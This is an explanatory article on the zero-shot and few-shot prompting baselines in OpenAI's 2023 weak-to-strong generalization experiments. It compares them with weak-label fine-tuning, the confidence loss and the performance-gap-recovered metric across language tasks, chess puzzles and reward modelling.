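# Prompting baselines in OpenAI's 2023 weak-to-strong generalization experiments

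## The weak-to-strong experiment and why prompting matters to it

Weak-to-strong generalization occurs when a capable machine learning model trains on the flawed labels of a less capable one and becomes more accurate than the model that produced them. The name comes from *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, a 2023 paper by Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI, which measured the effect in language models from the GPT-4 family. Most of the paper's experiments train the capable model, but a few only prompt it, giving it an instruction or some examples without changing the model itself. These prompting baselines help check the main result by indicating roughly how well the capable model could do before training on the weaker model's labels.

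### The problem behind the experiment

In 2023 developers steered chat assistants mainly with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People judge a model's answers, and training then makes the kind of answer they liked more common. This works as long as the judges can tell good answers from bad ones. Burns and colleagues imagine a future assistant that produces a million lines of complicated code. A human reviewer could not tell whether the code does what the user asked or is safe to run. The reviewer could still rate it, but some ratings would be wrong and nobody would know which. By April 2026, Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* treated this as a problem that might soon arise in practice, since models were already writing vast amounts of code.

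This problem is hard to study in advance because the OpenAI team had no model that far beyond human ability, and would have had no answer key to grade one with. So they used a small language model in place of the human supervisor and a large one in place of the superhuman system. This let them choose tasks with known answers, withhold those answers from the large model during training, and grade it against them afterwards.

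It is unclear whether the large model should outperform its supervisor. Training pushes it to reproduce the small model's labels, mistakes included, and with unlimited data it should imitate them perfectly and be exactly as accurate as the small model. But the large model also learned a great deal from pretraining, so rough labels might be enough to get it to use an ability it already has. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, a talk from the week the paper came out, Collin Burns said he had both intuitions and didn't know which to trust.

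### Three training runs and one ratio

For each task the researchers do the following:

1. They fine-tune a small model on ground-truth labels, the correct answers supplied with the dataset. This is the weak supervisor. It then predicts answers for examples it was not trained on, and these predictions, some of them wrong, are the weak labels.
2. They fine-tune a large model, the strong student, on the weak labels. No correct answers enter its training.
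3. They fine-tune a second copy of the large model on ground-truth labels. Its accuracy is the strong ceiling.

On the language tasks, the supervisor trained on one half of each dataset and labelled the other half. Its labels were probabilities, so a low-confidence "yes" might be 0.6 instead of 1.

When step 2 uses the ordinary loss, which simply penalises the student for departing from the weak labels, the procedure is naive weak fine-tuning. (The team also tried a confidence loss, an added term that rewards the student for trusting its own predictions.)

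The main measure is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student accuracy − weak supervisor accuracy) / (strong ceiling − weak supervisor accuracy)

Suppose the weak supervisor gets 60% of the test questions right, the ceiling is 80%, and the student gets 75%. The student has recovered 15 points of the 20-point gap, so the PGR is 15/20, or 75%. A student that only matches its supervisor has a PGR of 0%, one that reaches the ceiling has a PGR of 100%, and one that falls below its supervisor has a negative PGR. When the gap is narrow, the PGR is sensitive to small changes in student accuracy. If the supervisor got 78% right instead, a one-point change in student accuracy would move the PGR by 50 points.

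Step 3 and the final grading both need correct answers, which people supervising a superhuman system would not have. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, the conference version of the paper, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2024) defend the use of these answers as a tool for evaluation only. They also checked results against the correct answers while developing their methods, but held out GPT-4 and about half of the language tasks.

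The meaning of the ceiling is less settled. Burns and colleagues describe it as "everything the strong model knows", but this is only an approximation because training on correct answers can also add knowledge. EleutherAI, a research group that repeated the three steps with open models (a Llama 3 student with 8 billion parameters and a Qwen1.5 supervisor with half a billion), tried several changes to the training and found none that consistently helped. The group suggested that plain weak-to-strong training may already draw out nearly everything the strong model "knows" about these tasks. If so, part of the remaining gap to the ceiling reflects knowledge added by training on the ground-truth labels, and PGR understates how well training on the weak labels drew out what the strong model already knew.

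The formula also has no term for the strong model's performance before any training on the task, which is why the prompting baselines matter.

### Models, tasks and the first results

All the models in the OpenAI experiments are base models, which were pretrained to predict text but not trained afterwards to follow instructions. They share GPT-4's general architecture and pretraining data. GPT-4 is the largest of them and used about ten million times as much pretraining compute as the smallest. The team often uses the term "GPT-2-level" supervisor for a small model in this family with roughly GPT-2's ability. The experiments did not use the actual GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5.

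The first setting consists of 22 public language datasets, covering subjects such as ethics, commonsense reasoning and sentiment. The researchers turned each dataset into yes/no questions. They split each multiple-choice question into several items, each pairing the question with one candidate answer, and the model judged whether that answer was correct. They balanced the yes and no classes, so random guessing gives 50% accuracy.

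Naive weak fine-tuning did well on these tasks. Even with very weak supervisors, the students recovered more than 20% of the gap, and the largest students often recovered more than 50%. Burns and colleagues write that GPT-4 typically recovers about half the gap when it learns from a GPT-2-level model, but elsewhere they give a median of about 25% for the largest student in the same experiments. The lower figure is for the smallest supervisor in the series. The share of the gap recovered on these tasks rose with the size of both the supervisor and the student.

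The second setting is chess puzzles from the website Lichess. The model receives the moves of a game up to some position and must write the best next move. Because it produces a move instead of choosing between yes and no, guessing would not score 50%. PGR was close to zero with the smallest supervisors and could exceed 40% when supervisor and student were close in size. For a given supervisor, larger students recovered a smaller share of the gap, the opposite of the pattern on the language tasks.

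The third setting is reward modelling. A reward model predicts which of two replies to a user people would prefer, and RLHF then trains the assistant to write replies that the reward model scores highly. OpenAI used its own comparison data from ChatGPT. Naive weak fine-tuning usually recovered only about 10% of the gap and almost never more than 20%. This setting is the closest of the three to how developers align models, so its poor result should carry more weight than the results from the other two.

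### Fine-tuning and prompting

A language model's behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers it uses to turn input text into a prediction of what comes next. Fine-tuning adjusts the weights slightly after each labelled example to bring the model's output closer to the label. Prompting changes only the input and leaves the weights as they were.

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, compares fine-tuning with prompting, using English-to-French translation as an example. Fine-tuning typically takes thousands to hundreds of thousands of labelled examples. In few-shot prompting, the input contains a few English sentences with their French translations, followed by a new English sentence, and the model continues the text. Brown and colleagues usually included 10 to 100 examples, while the 2023 OpenAI team used five. In zero-shot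 prompting, the input contains an instruction to translate but no examples.

A base model has not been trained to follow instructions, so its prompt has to be a text whose most likely continuation is the right answer. For the language tasks, the prompt can be an instruction to respond with 1 if the answer shown is correct and 0 otherwise, followed by the question and the answer. Chess needs no instruction, because a game record cut off before the critical move would naturally continue with the next move.

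Brown and colleagues found that zero-shot accuracy rose steadily as models grew, and that few-shot accuracy rose faster. This matters for the weak-to-strong experiment because its most striking results come from the largest students, and a prompt that is useless on a small model may be a strong baseline on GPT-4.

### Eliciting and teaching

The hope is that weak supervision can work through elicitation, which gets a model to use knowledge it already has, rather than through teaching it something new. A weak supervisor could hardly teach a superhuman model to recognise dangerous code, but it might elicit that ability if the model picked it up in pretraining. OpenAI's *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023), the announcement published with the paper, argues that strong pretrained models do not need to learn new tasks from scratch.

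Accuracy alone does not show whether fine-tuning brought out an ability the model already had or taught it a new one. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, point out that a model with a hidden ability and a model without it can get the same zero-shot score, and that fine-tuning can raise the score in either case. The name of the training method does not settle the question either. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) notes that fine-tuning on good enough demonstrations may teach a model behaviour it would never have produced on its own.

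A prompt is more informative, but only when it succeeds. If a zero-shot prompt gets the right answers, the model already had the knowledge, because no training took place that could have added it. A failed prompt shows very little, because the model may lack the knowledge, the wording may be poor, or the model may not be answering in the expected format. Donoway and colleagues treat learning the format as separate from gaining a capability, and fine-tuning on weak labels can fix the format even when many of the labels are wrong. Few-shot prompts are harder to classify. Brown and colleagues deliberately left open whether a model learns a new task from the examples in its prompt or recognises one from pretraining.

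A model can also have the knowledge a task requires but lack any indication of what the researcher wants. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025), the researchers built a dataset of poem pairs in which the "better" poem was always the one that mentioned the sun. They told the model only to judge which poem was better, and applied a method that uses no outside labels. The method did no better than guessing. Spotting the word "sun" is presumably easy for a 70-billion-parameter model, but it had no hint that the word mattered. Labels or a more explicit instruction can supply that hint. Human preferences between chat replies may be a milder case of the same problem, and Burns and colleagues suggest that base models may not naturally represent those preferences.

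### What a high PGR could mean

At the talk in December 2023, one listener asked about a term missing from the formula, the large model's performance before it was fine-tuned on the weak labels. Another asked whether training with a step size of zero, which means ignoring the weak supervision altogether, would do better. Burns replied that zero-shot prompting was competitive for the very largest models and clearly worse for smaller ones.

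The invented example from earlier illustrates their concern. The supervisor scores 60%, the student 75% and the ceiling 80%, so the PGR is 75%. Suppose the untuned strong model already scores 76% when given a one-line instruction. The PGR stays the same because its three inputs haven't changed, but it would be odd to credit the weak labels with recovering most of the gap when a single sentence recovers slightly more. If the model had scored only 52% with that instruction, barely above guessing, training on the weak labels would have added an improvement that the instruction did not, even if part of it came only from teaching the model the answer format.

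Burns and colleagues acknowledge that PGRs might be high because the strong model's knowledge is easy to elicit, and that a simple prompt might be enough for many of the tasks. The effect would still be real, since the student would have outperformed the labels it trained on. But it would be weaker evidence about the case the experiment is meant to model, where the knowledge may be too hard to elicit with a simple prompt.

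The later paper *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, Anthropic, 2026) uses the same three-step design and the same ratio, and still includes a prompting baseline, zero-shot with a heavily optimised prompt. The OpenAI team tried zero-shot and five-shot prompting on only 7 of the 22 language tasks, and only zero-shot prompting on the chess puzzles. They reported no prompting baseline for reward modelling, where naive weak fine-tuning did worst.

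## The conditions compared and what each one was given

Burns and colleagues compared six ways of getting answers from the strong model on each of the seven language tasks where they tried prompting. Three prompted the model without fine-tuning it, and the other three fine-tuned it.

| Condition | Labels the strong model receives | Source of the labels | Do the weights change? |
|---|---|---|---|
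| Zero-shot prompting | None | None | No |
| Five-shot prompting with ground-truth labels | 5 | The dataset | No |
| Five-shot prompting with weak labels | 5 | The weak supervisor | No |
| Naive weak fine-tuning | Half the dataset | The weak supervisor | Yes |
| Weak fine-tuning with the confidence loss | Half the dataset | The weak supervisor, mixed with the student's own predictions | Yes |
| Fine-tuning on ground truth (the strong ceiling) | Half the dataset, in OpenAI's released code | The dataset | Yes |

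Two of these conditions give the strong model correct answers, but five correct labels are a much smaller unfair advantage than half a dataset of them. A weak supervisor could perhaps produce five by labeling only questions that are easy for it, and Burns and colleagues suggest studying a version of the problem in which the supervisor is reliable only on easy examples.

The weak labels also depend on correct answers, because the supervisor learned the task from correct labels on the other half of the dataset. Zero-shot prompting is the only condition that uses no labels, directly or indirectly.

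### Building a prompt for SciQ

SciQ, one of the seven tasks, comes from a set of 13,679 science questions that Welbl, Liu and Gardner introduced in *Crowdsourcing Multiple Choice Science Questions* (2017). Each question has one correct answer and three wrong ones. The multiple-choice version leaves out the passage that contains the answer, since including it would make the questions trivial. A model therefore has to rely on what it learned in training, which makes SciQ a good test of elicitation.

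The zero-shot prompt first describes the input: "There is a science knowledge question, followed by an answer." It then tells the model, "Respond with 1 if the answer is correct, and with 0 otherwise." A question and one candidate answer follow, such as "Which planet is closest to the Sun?" and "Mercury", for which the correct continuation is 1.

For five-shot prompting, the team added five labelled examples to the same text. Burns and colleagues do not print a complete prompt, but the natural place for the examples is between the instruction and the new question. With invented questions, they might look like this:

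| Question and candidate answer | Ground-truth label | Weak label |
|---|---|---|
| Which gas do plants absorb for photosynthesis? Carbon dioxide | 1 | 1 |
| Which planet is the hottest? Mercury | 0 | 1 |
| What force pulls a dropped ball to the ground? Gravity | 1 | 1 |
| Which organ pumps blood around the body? The liver | 0 | 0 |
| What is the chemical symbol for sodium? Na | 1 | 0 |

The prompt contains only one of the two label columns. The ground-truth labels agree with the instruction. In the weak labels, the supervisor has wrongly accepted Mercury and rejected Na, so those two examples contradict the instruction for a model that has learned some science. The model can still learn the answer format, since every example ends in a single digit.

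The prompts for three other tasks, CosmosQA, QuAIL and Social IQa, use nearly the same instruction but also mention context that comes before the question. In the last three tasks, which come from the ETHICS dataset, the model judges whether an excuse is valid (Deontology), whether a statement is "correct or just" (Justice), or whether a judgement of a person is correct (Virtue). These instructions leave more room for interpretation, so five labelled examples might help by hinting at what the dataset treats as valid, though they could hardly teach a model much chemistry.

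### How many of the five weak labels are wrong

Suppose the weak supervisor is right 70% of the time and its errors are independent. Five weak labels then contain 5 × 0.3 = 1.5 errors on average. The chance that all five are correct is 0.7⁵, or about 17%, and the chance that most of them (at least three) are wrong is about 16%.

Independence is a reasonable assumption if the five items are a random sample from a large dataset. It fails if the prompt includes both a right and a wrong answer to the same question, because a supervisor that misjudges one will probably misjudge the other. Burns and colleagues found that the weak labels were typically well calibrated, so labels with 90% confidence were right about 90% of the time. The five labels the supervisor was most confident about would therefore usually contain fewer than 1.5 errors.

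### What fine-tuning gets that a prompt does not

Fine-tuning uses far more labels than prompting. SciQ has 11,679 training questions. If the OpenAI team used all of them and made two yes/no items from each, one with a right answer and one with a wrong answer, the student's half came to about 11,700 items. A supervisor that is right 70% of the time would mislabel roughly 3,500 of them.

With that many labels, luck hardly affects the share of errors, but the errors can form a pattern. For example, a supervisor might tend to accept any answer that shares a word with the question. The student would be trained on many examples of this mistake and could learn to repeat it, which it could hardly do from one or two bad labels in a prompt. In a February 2024 talk, Burns and colleagues said that more data could sometimes lower the PGR because the student overfits to the weak labels.

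The weak labels also carry more information in fine-tuning, where they are probabilities. A label of 0.55 moves the student only slightly towards "yes", while one of 0.99 moves it much further. Because the supervisor's confidence is well calibrated, the probabilities indicate fairly well which labels are likely to be wrong. The labels in a prompt are presumably plain 0s and 1s, since the instruction asks for those answers, which would make guesses indistinguishable from near-certain labels.

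Fine-tuning also changes how the model gives its answer. A language model normally ends in an unembedding layer, which scores every token (a word, part of a word or symbol) as a possible continuation. The team replaced this layer with a classification head that has two outputs, one for each class. They initialized the head with the unembedding weights of the tokens "0" and "1", so before any training its outputs are the base model's scores for those two tokens. A student "trained" with a step size of zero would therefore be very close to a zero-shot baseline, apart from any difference in the input text.

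The prompted and fine-tuned models may well have received different input text. In the code that Burns and colleagues released, the SciQ input for fine-tuning contains only the question and the candidate answer, with no instruction. They warn that the code does not use exactly the same settings as the paper, and one difference is that it starts the classification head at zero instead of using the weights for the two digits. But if the paper's fine-tuning inputs also lacked an instruction, the student had to infer the task from noisy labels, while the prompted model was given a description of it.

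Training ran for two epochs (passes through the data) in batches of 32, which for SciQ would be around 730 updates to the weights. The team could also stop training early, based on how well the student agreed with the weak labels in a separate validation set. That set added more weak labels but no correct ones. Judging by Burns and colleagues' figures for the language tasks, early stopping raised the PGR by about 5 percentage points over training to the end. Using the correct answers to choose the stopping point would have raised it by 15, but they rightly call that cheating.

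The team tuned its methods' settings on smaller models and eight of the datasets. It describes its prompts only as simple and custom-made, whereas the 2026 Anthropic study used a heavily optimised prompt.

### The confidence loss

Naive weak fine-tuning pushes the student towards every weak label, right or wrong. The confidence loss adds a second push, towards the student's own current answer:

L = (1 − α) · CE(f(x), f_w(x)) + α · CE(f(x), f̂_t(x))

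- x is one item, such as a SciQ question with a candidate answer.
- f(x) is the student's probability that the label should be 1.
- f_w(x) is the weak label, which is the supervisor's probability for the same thing.
- f̂_t(x) is the student's own prediction turned into a firm answer. It is 1 if f(x) is above a threshold t, and 0 otherwise.
- CE is cross-entropy, a penalty that is smallest when the prediction matches the target and grows as the two move apart.
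- α is the weight on the student's own answer. With α at 0, the formula reduces to the naive loss.

The team raised α steadily from 0 over the first 20% of training, up to 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others. They reset the threshold t for each batch so that exactly half the items counted as a 1. Without a rule like this, the student could reduce the second penalty just by becoming confident that every answer is correct. The rule also uses the fact that the two classes are equally common, which the prompts do not mention. Burns and colleagues found that this balancing made little difference in most cases but helped significantly in a few.

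They also point out that the formula is equivalent to training on a single blended target, (1 − α) · f_w(x) + α · f̂_t(x). In the invented example where the supervisor wrongly accepts Mercury as the hottest planet, suppose the weak label is 0.7 and the student's probability is 0.2, which leans towards the correct answer, 0. The naive loss would pull the student up towards 0.7. With α at 0.5 the target is 0.35, and with α at 0.75 it is 0.175, slightly below the student's existing 0.2.

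Once α passes 0.5, about 13% of the way through training for the largest students, the blended target always falls on the side of the student's own firm answer, however confident the supervisor is. A weak label can still lower the student's confidence in that answer. This condition therefore relies heavily on the answers the student gives after brief training on the task, and in that respect it falls somewhere between naive weak fine-tuning and prompting.

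The confidence loss is likely to help when the student knows much more than its supervisor. Across all 22 language tasks, with the smallest supervisor and the largest student, it raised the median PGR from about 25% to nearly 80%. For smaller students it did slightly worse than the naive loss. It also made students agree less often with their supervisors, mainly because they copied fewer of the supervisors' mistakes. In the February 2024 talk, Burns and colleagues said that it worsened results on two or three of the 22 datasets and did not help with reward modelling.

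Comparisons between studies depend on which loss each one uses. EleutherAI's replication included the confidence term by default, with α at 0.5, so its standard runs correspond to the confidence-loss condition, not to naive weak fine-tuning.

### Which comparisons isolate one factor

Comparing five-shot prompting with weak labels to five-shot prompting with ground-truth labels is the cleanest test of label quality, because the instruction, the number of examples and the model's weights all stay the same. If both prompts contain the same five items, any difference in accuracy comes from the labels. Similarly, comparing naive fine-tuning on weak labels to fine-tuning on weak labels with the confidence loss isolates the effect of the added loss term, including its assumption about class balance.

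Comparing naive weak fine-tuning with fine-tuning on ground truth also nearly isolates the effect of label quality. However, the weak labels are probabilities while the correct ones are 0s and 1s, and the two models may not have trained on the same items. Burns and colleagues released two versions of their training script. The original trains the student and the ceiling on the same half of the data, but the newer one trains the ceiling on the supervisor's half. The difference in items probably matters little, since each half has thousands of them.

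The comparison between zero-shot and five-shot prompting is harder to interpret. Five correctly labelled examples give the model some information about the task, but they also show it what typical questions look like and how to format an answer. Separating these effects would require prompts with uninformative labels, which later researchers tried with open models.

The comparison that matters most for the weak-to-strong result, between five-shot prompting with weak labels and naive weak fine-tuning, is also the least controlled. Both use the same supervisor, but they differ in the number of labels, the information in each label, the form of the output, whether the weights change, and probably whether the model sees an instruction. For the largest students, prompting was competitive with or better than naive weak fine-tuning. This does not mean that five weak labels are as useful as thousands.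 The written instruction may account for most of the prompt's performance, or the thousands of labels may help the student but also teach it the supervisor's mistakes.

Fine-tuning on weak labels with the full instruction in every input would have helped to separate these explanations, as would prompting with many more than five weak labels. Neither run is among the six conditions.

### Details missing from the paper

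Burns and colleagues describe the prompting experiments much more briefly than the fine-tuning ones. Among the things they leave unstated are:

- how they chose the five examples, and whether they balanced them as far as an odd number allows;
- how many different sets of five they drew and averaged over;
- whether the weak-label and ground-truth prompts contained the same five items;
- whether they rounded the weak labels to 0 or 1 before putting them in the prompt;
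- how they read the model's answer, for example by comparing the probabilities of "0" and "1" or by letting the model write freely;
- whether they tried several wordings of each prompt.

The code that Burns and colleagues released does not settle any of this, because it contains no prompting experiments.

The way answers were read could considerably affect the weaker models' scores. If a model wrote freely, any reply other than 0 or 1 might count as wrong, and the score would partly measure whether a base model can follow an instruction. Comparing the two digits' probabilities would avoid that problem, but a model that gave "1" the higher probability on every item would still score only 50%, even if that probability was higher when the answer was correct.

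The number of draws matters most for the weak-label prompts. If the team used a single set of five examples per task, the average over the seven tasks would depend on only 35 weak labels. With a supervisor that is right 70% of the time, 10 or 11 of those labels would be wrong on average, but 8 or 13 would not be unusual. A gap of a point or two between weak-label prompting and weak fine-tuning could then be due to which examples were in the prompts.

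## The seven language tasks: where prompting caught up with fine-tuning

Averaged over the seven language tasks, five-shot prompting with weak labels caught up with naive fine-tuning on weak labels only for the largest students. Even for those students, fine-tuning with the confidence loss generally did better than prompting. Burns and colleagues give no prompting results for individual tasks, so readers cannot tell on which ones prompting did as well as fine-tuning.

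All the prompting results for language tasks appear in one three-panel figure. Each panel plots average test accuracy against the strong model's pretraining compute, as a fraction of GPT-4's. Burns and colleagues describe the curves with words such as "poor" and "competitive" but give no numerical values for them.

### What the seven tasks cover

The seven tasks are four question-answering datasets (CosmosQA, QuAIL, SciQ and Social IQa) and three sets of moral judgements from ETHICS (Deontology, Justice and Virtue). Burns and colleagues call the seven representative but do not explain how they chose them.

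The seven tasks leave out several kinds that are in the full set of 22. Some of these involve judging whether a review or tweet is positive, a sentence is grammatical, or two sentences mean the same thing. Others involve judging whether one statement follows from another, or whether a word has the same sense in two sentences. The prompting results are therefore better evidence about question answering and moral judgement than about the 22 tasks as a whole.

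The seven tasks also test different skills. SciQ tests recall, with questions such as what type of organism people commonly use to make cheese and yogurt (an example from *Crowdsourcing Multiple Choice Science Questions*). QuAIL mostly tests reading. *Getting Closer to AI Complete Question Answering* (Rogers, Kovaleva and colleagues, 2020) introduced it with 15,000 questions about 800 texts, including some questions the text does not answer.

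The QuAIL instruction also shows how little the OpenAI team polished its prompts. It describes every text as a "news context", but the dataset's project page lists four genres: fiction, news, blogs and user stories. The genres are balanced, so the description is wrong for about three quarters of the texts. A model as capable as GPT-4 could probably work around this, but a smaller one might not.

### Prompts with correct labels

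One panel compares zero-shot prompting, five-shot prompting with ground-truth labels, and fine-tuning on ground-truth labels. The fine-tuning curve is the strong ceiling, the best result in the experiment, so the panel shows how close prompting comes to it.

Burns and colleagues describe zero-shot and five-shot accuracy as poor for most model sizes, well short of fine-tuning, but say that both improved drastically in larger models. For the largest models, five-shot prompting was competitive with fine-tuning on many of the tasks. In the paper, they make this claim only for five-shot prompting, but Burns said at the December 2023 talk that zero-shot prompting was also competitive for the very largest models.

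It is unclear how many models count as "the largest". A chess experiment in the paper's appendix labels nine model sizes, and the second and third largest have about 1/40 and 1/250 of GPT-4's compute. If the prompting experiments used the same series, "the largest models" could mean GPT-4 and one or two others, and prompting could have caught up anywhere within a wide range of compute.

The comparison's horizontal axis starts at about 1/100,000 of GPT-4's compute, while the main fine-tuning results go down to about 1/100,000,000. Prompting therefore already worked poorly for models much larger than the smallest weak supervisors.

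For the largest models, prompting with five correctly labeled examples worked nearly as well as fine-tuning on half a dataset. On a task where five such examples reach the strong ceiling, training on weak labels can do little better than prompting.

For the smaller models, the number of labels may explain much of fine-tuning's lead. *Few shot Fine tuning vs. In context Learning* (2023) compared the two methods with equal numbers of examples, in models with 125 million to 30 billion parameters. On test sets that differed from the training data, the methods generalised similarly, and the results of both varied a lot. OpenAI's panel compares the methods with different numbers of labels, so it cannot show that prompting a small model with five examples works worse than fine-tuning it on the same five.

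### Prompts with weak labels

Another panel shows that accuracy was lower when the five labels came from the weak supervisor than when they were ground truth, and that it rose as the supervisor got stronger. Burns and colleagues conclude that learning from weak labels is a nontrivial problem for prompting too.

The effect of the supervisor's strength is easy to see from how often the five labels are all correct. If errors are independent, the chances are:

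| Supervisor accuracy | Average number of wrong labels | Chance that all five are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 8% |
| 70% | 1.5 | 17% |
| 80% | 1 | 33% |
| 90% | 0.5 | 59% |

Most weak-label prompts are therefore the same as prompts with ground-truth labels when the supervisor is right 90% of the time, but very few are when it is right 60% of the time.

This panel also shows the zero-shot curve, but Burns and colleagues don't discuss how it compares with the weak-label curves. This omission is important because if weak-label prompts did worse than zero-shot prompts, someone with only a weak supervisor would do better to leave the five labels out.

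The paper also does not report whether the prompted students beat their supervisors. The largest students probably did, at least on average, because prompting them roughly matched or beat naive weak fine-tuning, and the fine-tuned students consistently beat their supervisors. Smaller students prompted with weak labels may well have been less accurate than the models that produced those labels. A PGR for prompting would settle this, but the paper gives neither that figure nor the supervisors' average accuracy on these seven tasks, which is needed to calculate it.

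### Prompting and fine-tuning with the same supervisor

The remaining panel compares three ways of using a weak supervisor: five-shot prompting, naive weak fine-tuning, and fine-tuning with the confidence loss.

For smaller students, prompting performed poorly and naive weak fine-tuning was clearly better. For the largest students, prompting was competitive with naive weak fine-tuning or outperformed it. Fine-tuning with the confidence loss still generally did better than prompting, though Burns and colleagues do not say where the exceptions were or how large the lead was.

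If the seven tasks resembled the full set of 22, the PGR from prompting the largest student with the smallest supervisor's labels would have fallen between the median PGRs for the two kinds of fine-tuning, about 25% and nearly 80%. Even this very wide range is uncertain, because the prompting figure uses averages instead of medians.

Prompting may have caught up partly because naive weak fine-tuning often loses accuracy during training when the student is much larger than its supervisor. The student's accuracy rises early, then falls as it starts to copy the supervisor's errors, and the team's early stopping only partly prevented this. Choosing the stopping point with the correct answers would have raised the PGR by another 15 percentage points for the naive method, but only about 5 for the confidence loss. So naive fine-tuning was losing a good deal of accuracy in some of the pairs where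 prompting looked strongest. Prompting generally did not catch up with the confidence loss, which reduces this problem.

The OpenAI team treated prompting and fine-tuning as alternatives, but they can be combined. *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation* (2024) tried this on yes/no language tasks from the OpenAI experiments. Adding a few-shot prompt to fine-tuning raised accuracy by up to 5 percentage points for the same labelling budget. If that also holds for GPT-4, a prompt that only matches weak fine-tuning could still be worth adding to it.

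### Which tasks showed a match?

In their published results, Burns and colleagues don't name the tasks where prompting caught up with fine-tuning or those where it didn't. With ground-truth labels, they report that five-shot prompting was competitive "on many tasks", which implies that it fell short on at least one of the seven. For weak labels, they don't say how many tasks showed a match.

The paper's other plots don't help. Some show each of the 22 datasets separately, but the team replaced the dataset names with randomly ordered numbers "for confidentiality". Those plots also contain no prompting results, so working out which number was SciQ would only show how fine-tuning did on it.

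A reader could easily mistake another set of printed averages for the missing numbers. Next to its summary of prompting, the conference version gives an average accuracy of 82% for fine-tuning on ground-truth labels. That figure comes from an experiment with linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's internal activations. The experiment used "a subset" of the language tasks, and nothing indicates that it was the same seven.

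Prompting could beat naive weak fine-tuning on average across the seven tasks while losing on most of them. For example, if it won by 10 points on two tasks and lost by 3 points on the other five, its average lead would be (20 − 15)/7, or about 0.7 points.

Later studies of other tasks did find uneven results of this kind. *AIn't Nothing But a Survey?* (2025) tested how well language models could sort answers to a German survey into categories. A fine-tuned GPT model scored 0.87 on macro F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that gives each category equal weight. Few-shot prompting scored 0.16 lower. But the improvement from fine-tuning was large for only six categories and small for the rest, partly because few-shot prompting already did well on some of them.

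*Towards Reliable Multilingual LLMs-as-a-Judge* (2026) found that the effect of fine-tuning on models' ratings of text quality depended on the type of judgement. Fine-tuning Latxa, a 70-billion-parameter model, slightly improved its ratings of qualities such as conciseness and readability but made most other ratings worse, including those for factuality. Zero-shot prompting was more reliable where the rating depended on knowledge or reasoning. The fine-tuning data came from a different domain than the test data, a disadvantage fine-tuning did not have in OpenAI's experiments.

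If the same split held for OpenAI's seven tasks, I would guess that prompting is most likely to match fine-tuning on SciQ, which depends on knowledge, and least likely on the ETHICS tasks, whose instructions are vaguer.

 

Separate scores for SciQ and QuAIL would be especially useful. Burns and colleagues think it highly likely that GPT-4's pretraining data contained questions similar to SciQ's, whereas Rogers and colleagues describe QuAIL's questions as unlikely to appear in pretraining data. If a prompt matched fine-tuning on both, it would be harder to explain the result by the model having seen similar questions in pretraining.

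### Two summaries of the same experiment

The conference version of the paper, published in July 2024, keeps the preprint's account of the prompting results in its appendix. Burns and colleagues also added a short summary to the main text, with a different comparison. They write that few-shot prompting with ground-truth labels becomes competitive with weak-to-strong fine-tuning "at the very largest model sizes".

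The preprint uses the weak supervisor's labels for both prompting and fine-tuning, so it tests which method works better on the strong model when only that supervisor is available. The conference summary compares prompting with five correct labels to fine-tuning on thousands of weak ones, so the two methods differ in the quality of their labels as well as in how they use them.

The preprint makes a stronger claim than the conference version's main text about how prompting compares with naive weak fine-tuning. Correct labels gave better results than weak ones, so if a prompt with weak labels matches naive weak fine-tuning, a prompt with ground-truth labels should at least match it too, but the reverse does not follow. Someone who read only the conference version's main text might conclude that prompting needed correct labels to match naive weak fine-tuning, although the largest students matched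 it with weak labels.

The conference version seems to make a stronger claim for the confidence loss than the preprint does. The preprint says fine-tuning with the confidence loss generally outperforms prompting with weak labels. The conference summary says it generally outperforms "few-shot prompting", which in context appears to mean prompting with ground-truth labels. The summary also says the confidence loss is significantly better than prompting at small and intermediate model sizes.

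This is compatible with the finding that prompting with five correct labels was competitive with the strong ceiling on many tasks, if "competitive" allows a gap of a few points. In a made-up example, the strong ceiling could score 90%, fine-tuning with the confidence loss 87%, and the five-shot prompt with correct labels 85%.

Anyone paying for labels faces the trade-off in the conference summary. *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation* found that when researchers fine-tune on a fixed budget, the best choice is sometimes more labels, sometimes better labels, and sometimes a mixture. A prompt with five correct labels is an extreme case of choosing quality over quantity.

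### Who did better, by student size

The table combines findings from both versions of the paper. Its entries describe averages over the seven tasks, except those with the phrase "many tasks".

| Comparison | Smaller students | Largest students |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot prompting or fine-tuning on ground truth | Fine-tuning | Prompting improves sharply, but the paper does not call it a match |
| Five-shot prompting with ground-truth labels or fine-tuning on ground truth | Fine-tuning | Competitive on many tasks |
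| Five-shot prompting with weak labels or with ground-truth labels | Ground-truth labels (not broken down by size) | Ground-truth labels (not broken down by size) |
| Five-shot prompting with weak labels or naive weak fine-tuning | Fine-tuning | Competitive, or prompting ahead |
| Five-shot prompting with weak labels or fine-tuning with the confidence loss | Confidence loss | Confidence loss, generally |
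| Five-shot prompting with ground-truth labels or naive weak fine-tuning | Fine-tuning, by implication | Competitive at the very largest sizes |
| Five-shot prompting with ground-truth labels or fine-tuning with the confidence loss | Confidence loss, significantly | Confidence loss, generally |

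## Chess puzzles and reward modelling: one zero-shot baseline and one gap

The OpenAI team tried only zero-shot prompting on the chess puzzles. Some students trained on weak labels were less accurate than the same model without fine-tuning. There is no such comparison for reward modelling.

### A prompt with no instruction

The chess prompt is just the game record up to the puzzle position. One example from Burns and colleagues ends with "22. Rc1 22...", and the correct continuation is "Qxc1+". Black's queen takes a rook with check, and if White's bishop takes the queen, Black's rook gives checkmate.

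The odd numbering copies the format of the chess games in GPT-4's pretraining data. An added instruction would make the prompt look less like those games and might lower accuracy. The format can matter after fine-tuning too. The forum post *fine tuning is not sufficient for capability elicitation* reports that GPT-3.5 fine-tuned to play chess did much better when the game so far was one block of moves than when each move was a separate chat message.

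The team used 50,000 puzzles to train the weak supervisors, another 50,000 for weak-to-strong fine-tuning, and 5,000 for testing. The models produced both the weak labels and the test answers by greedy decoding, always outputting the most likely next token. Each weak label is therefore a single move, with no information about the supervisor's confidence, unlike the probabilities used as labels on the language tasks.

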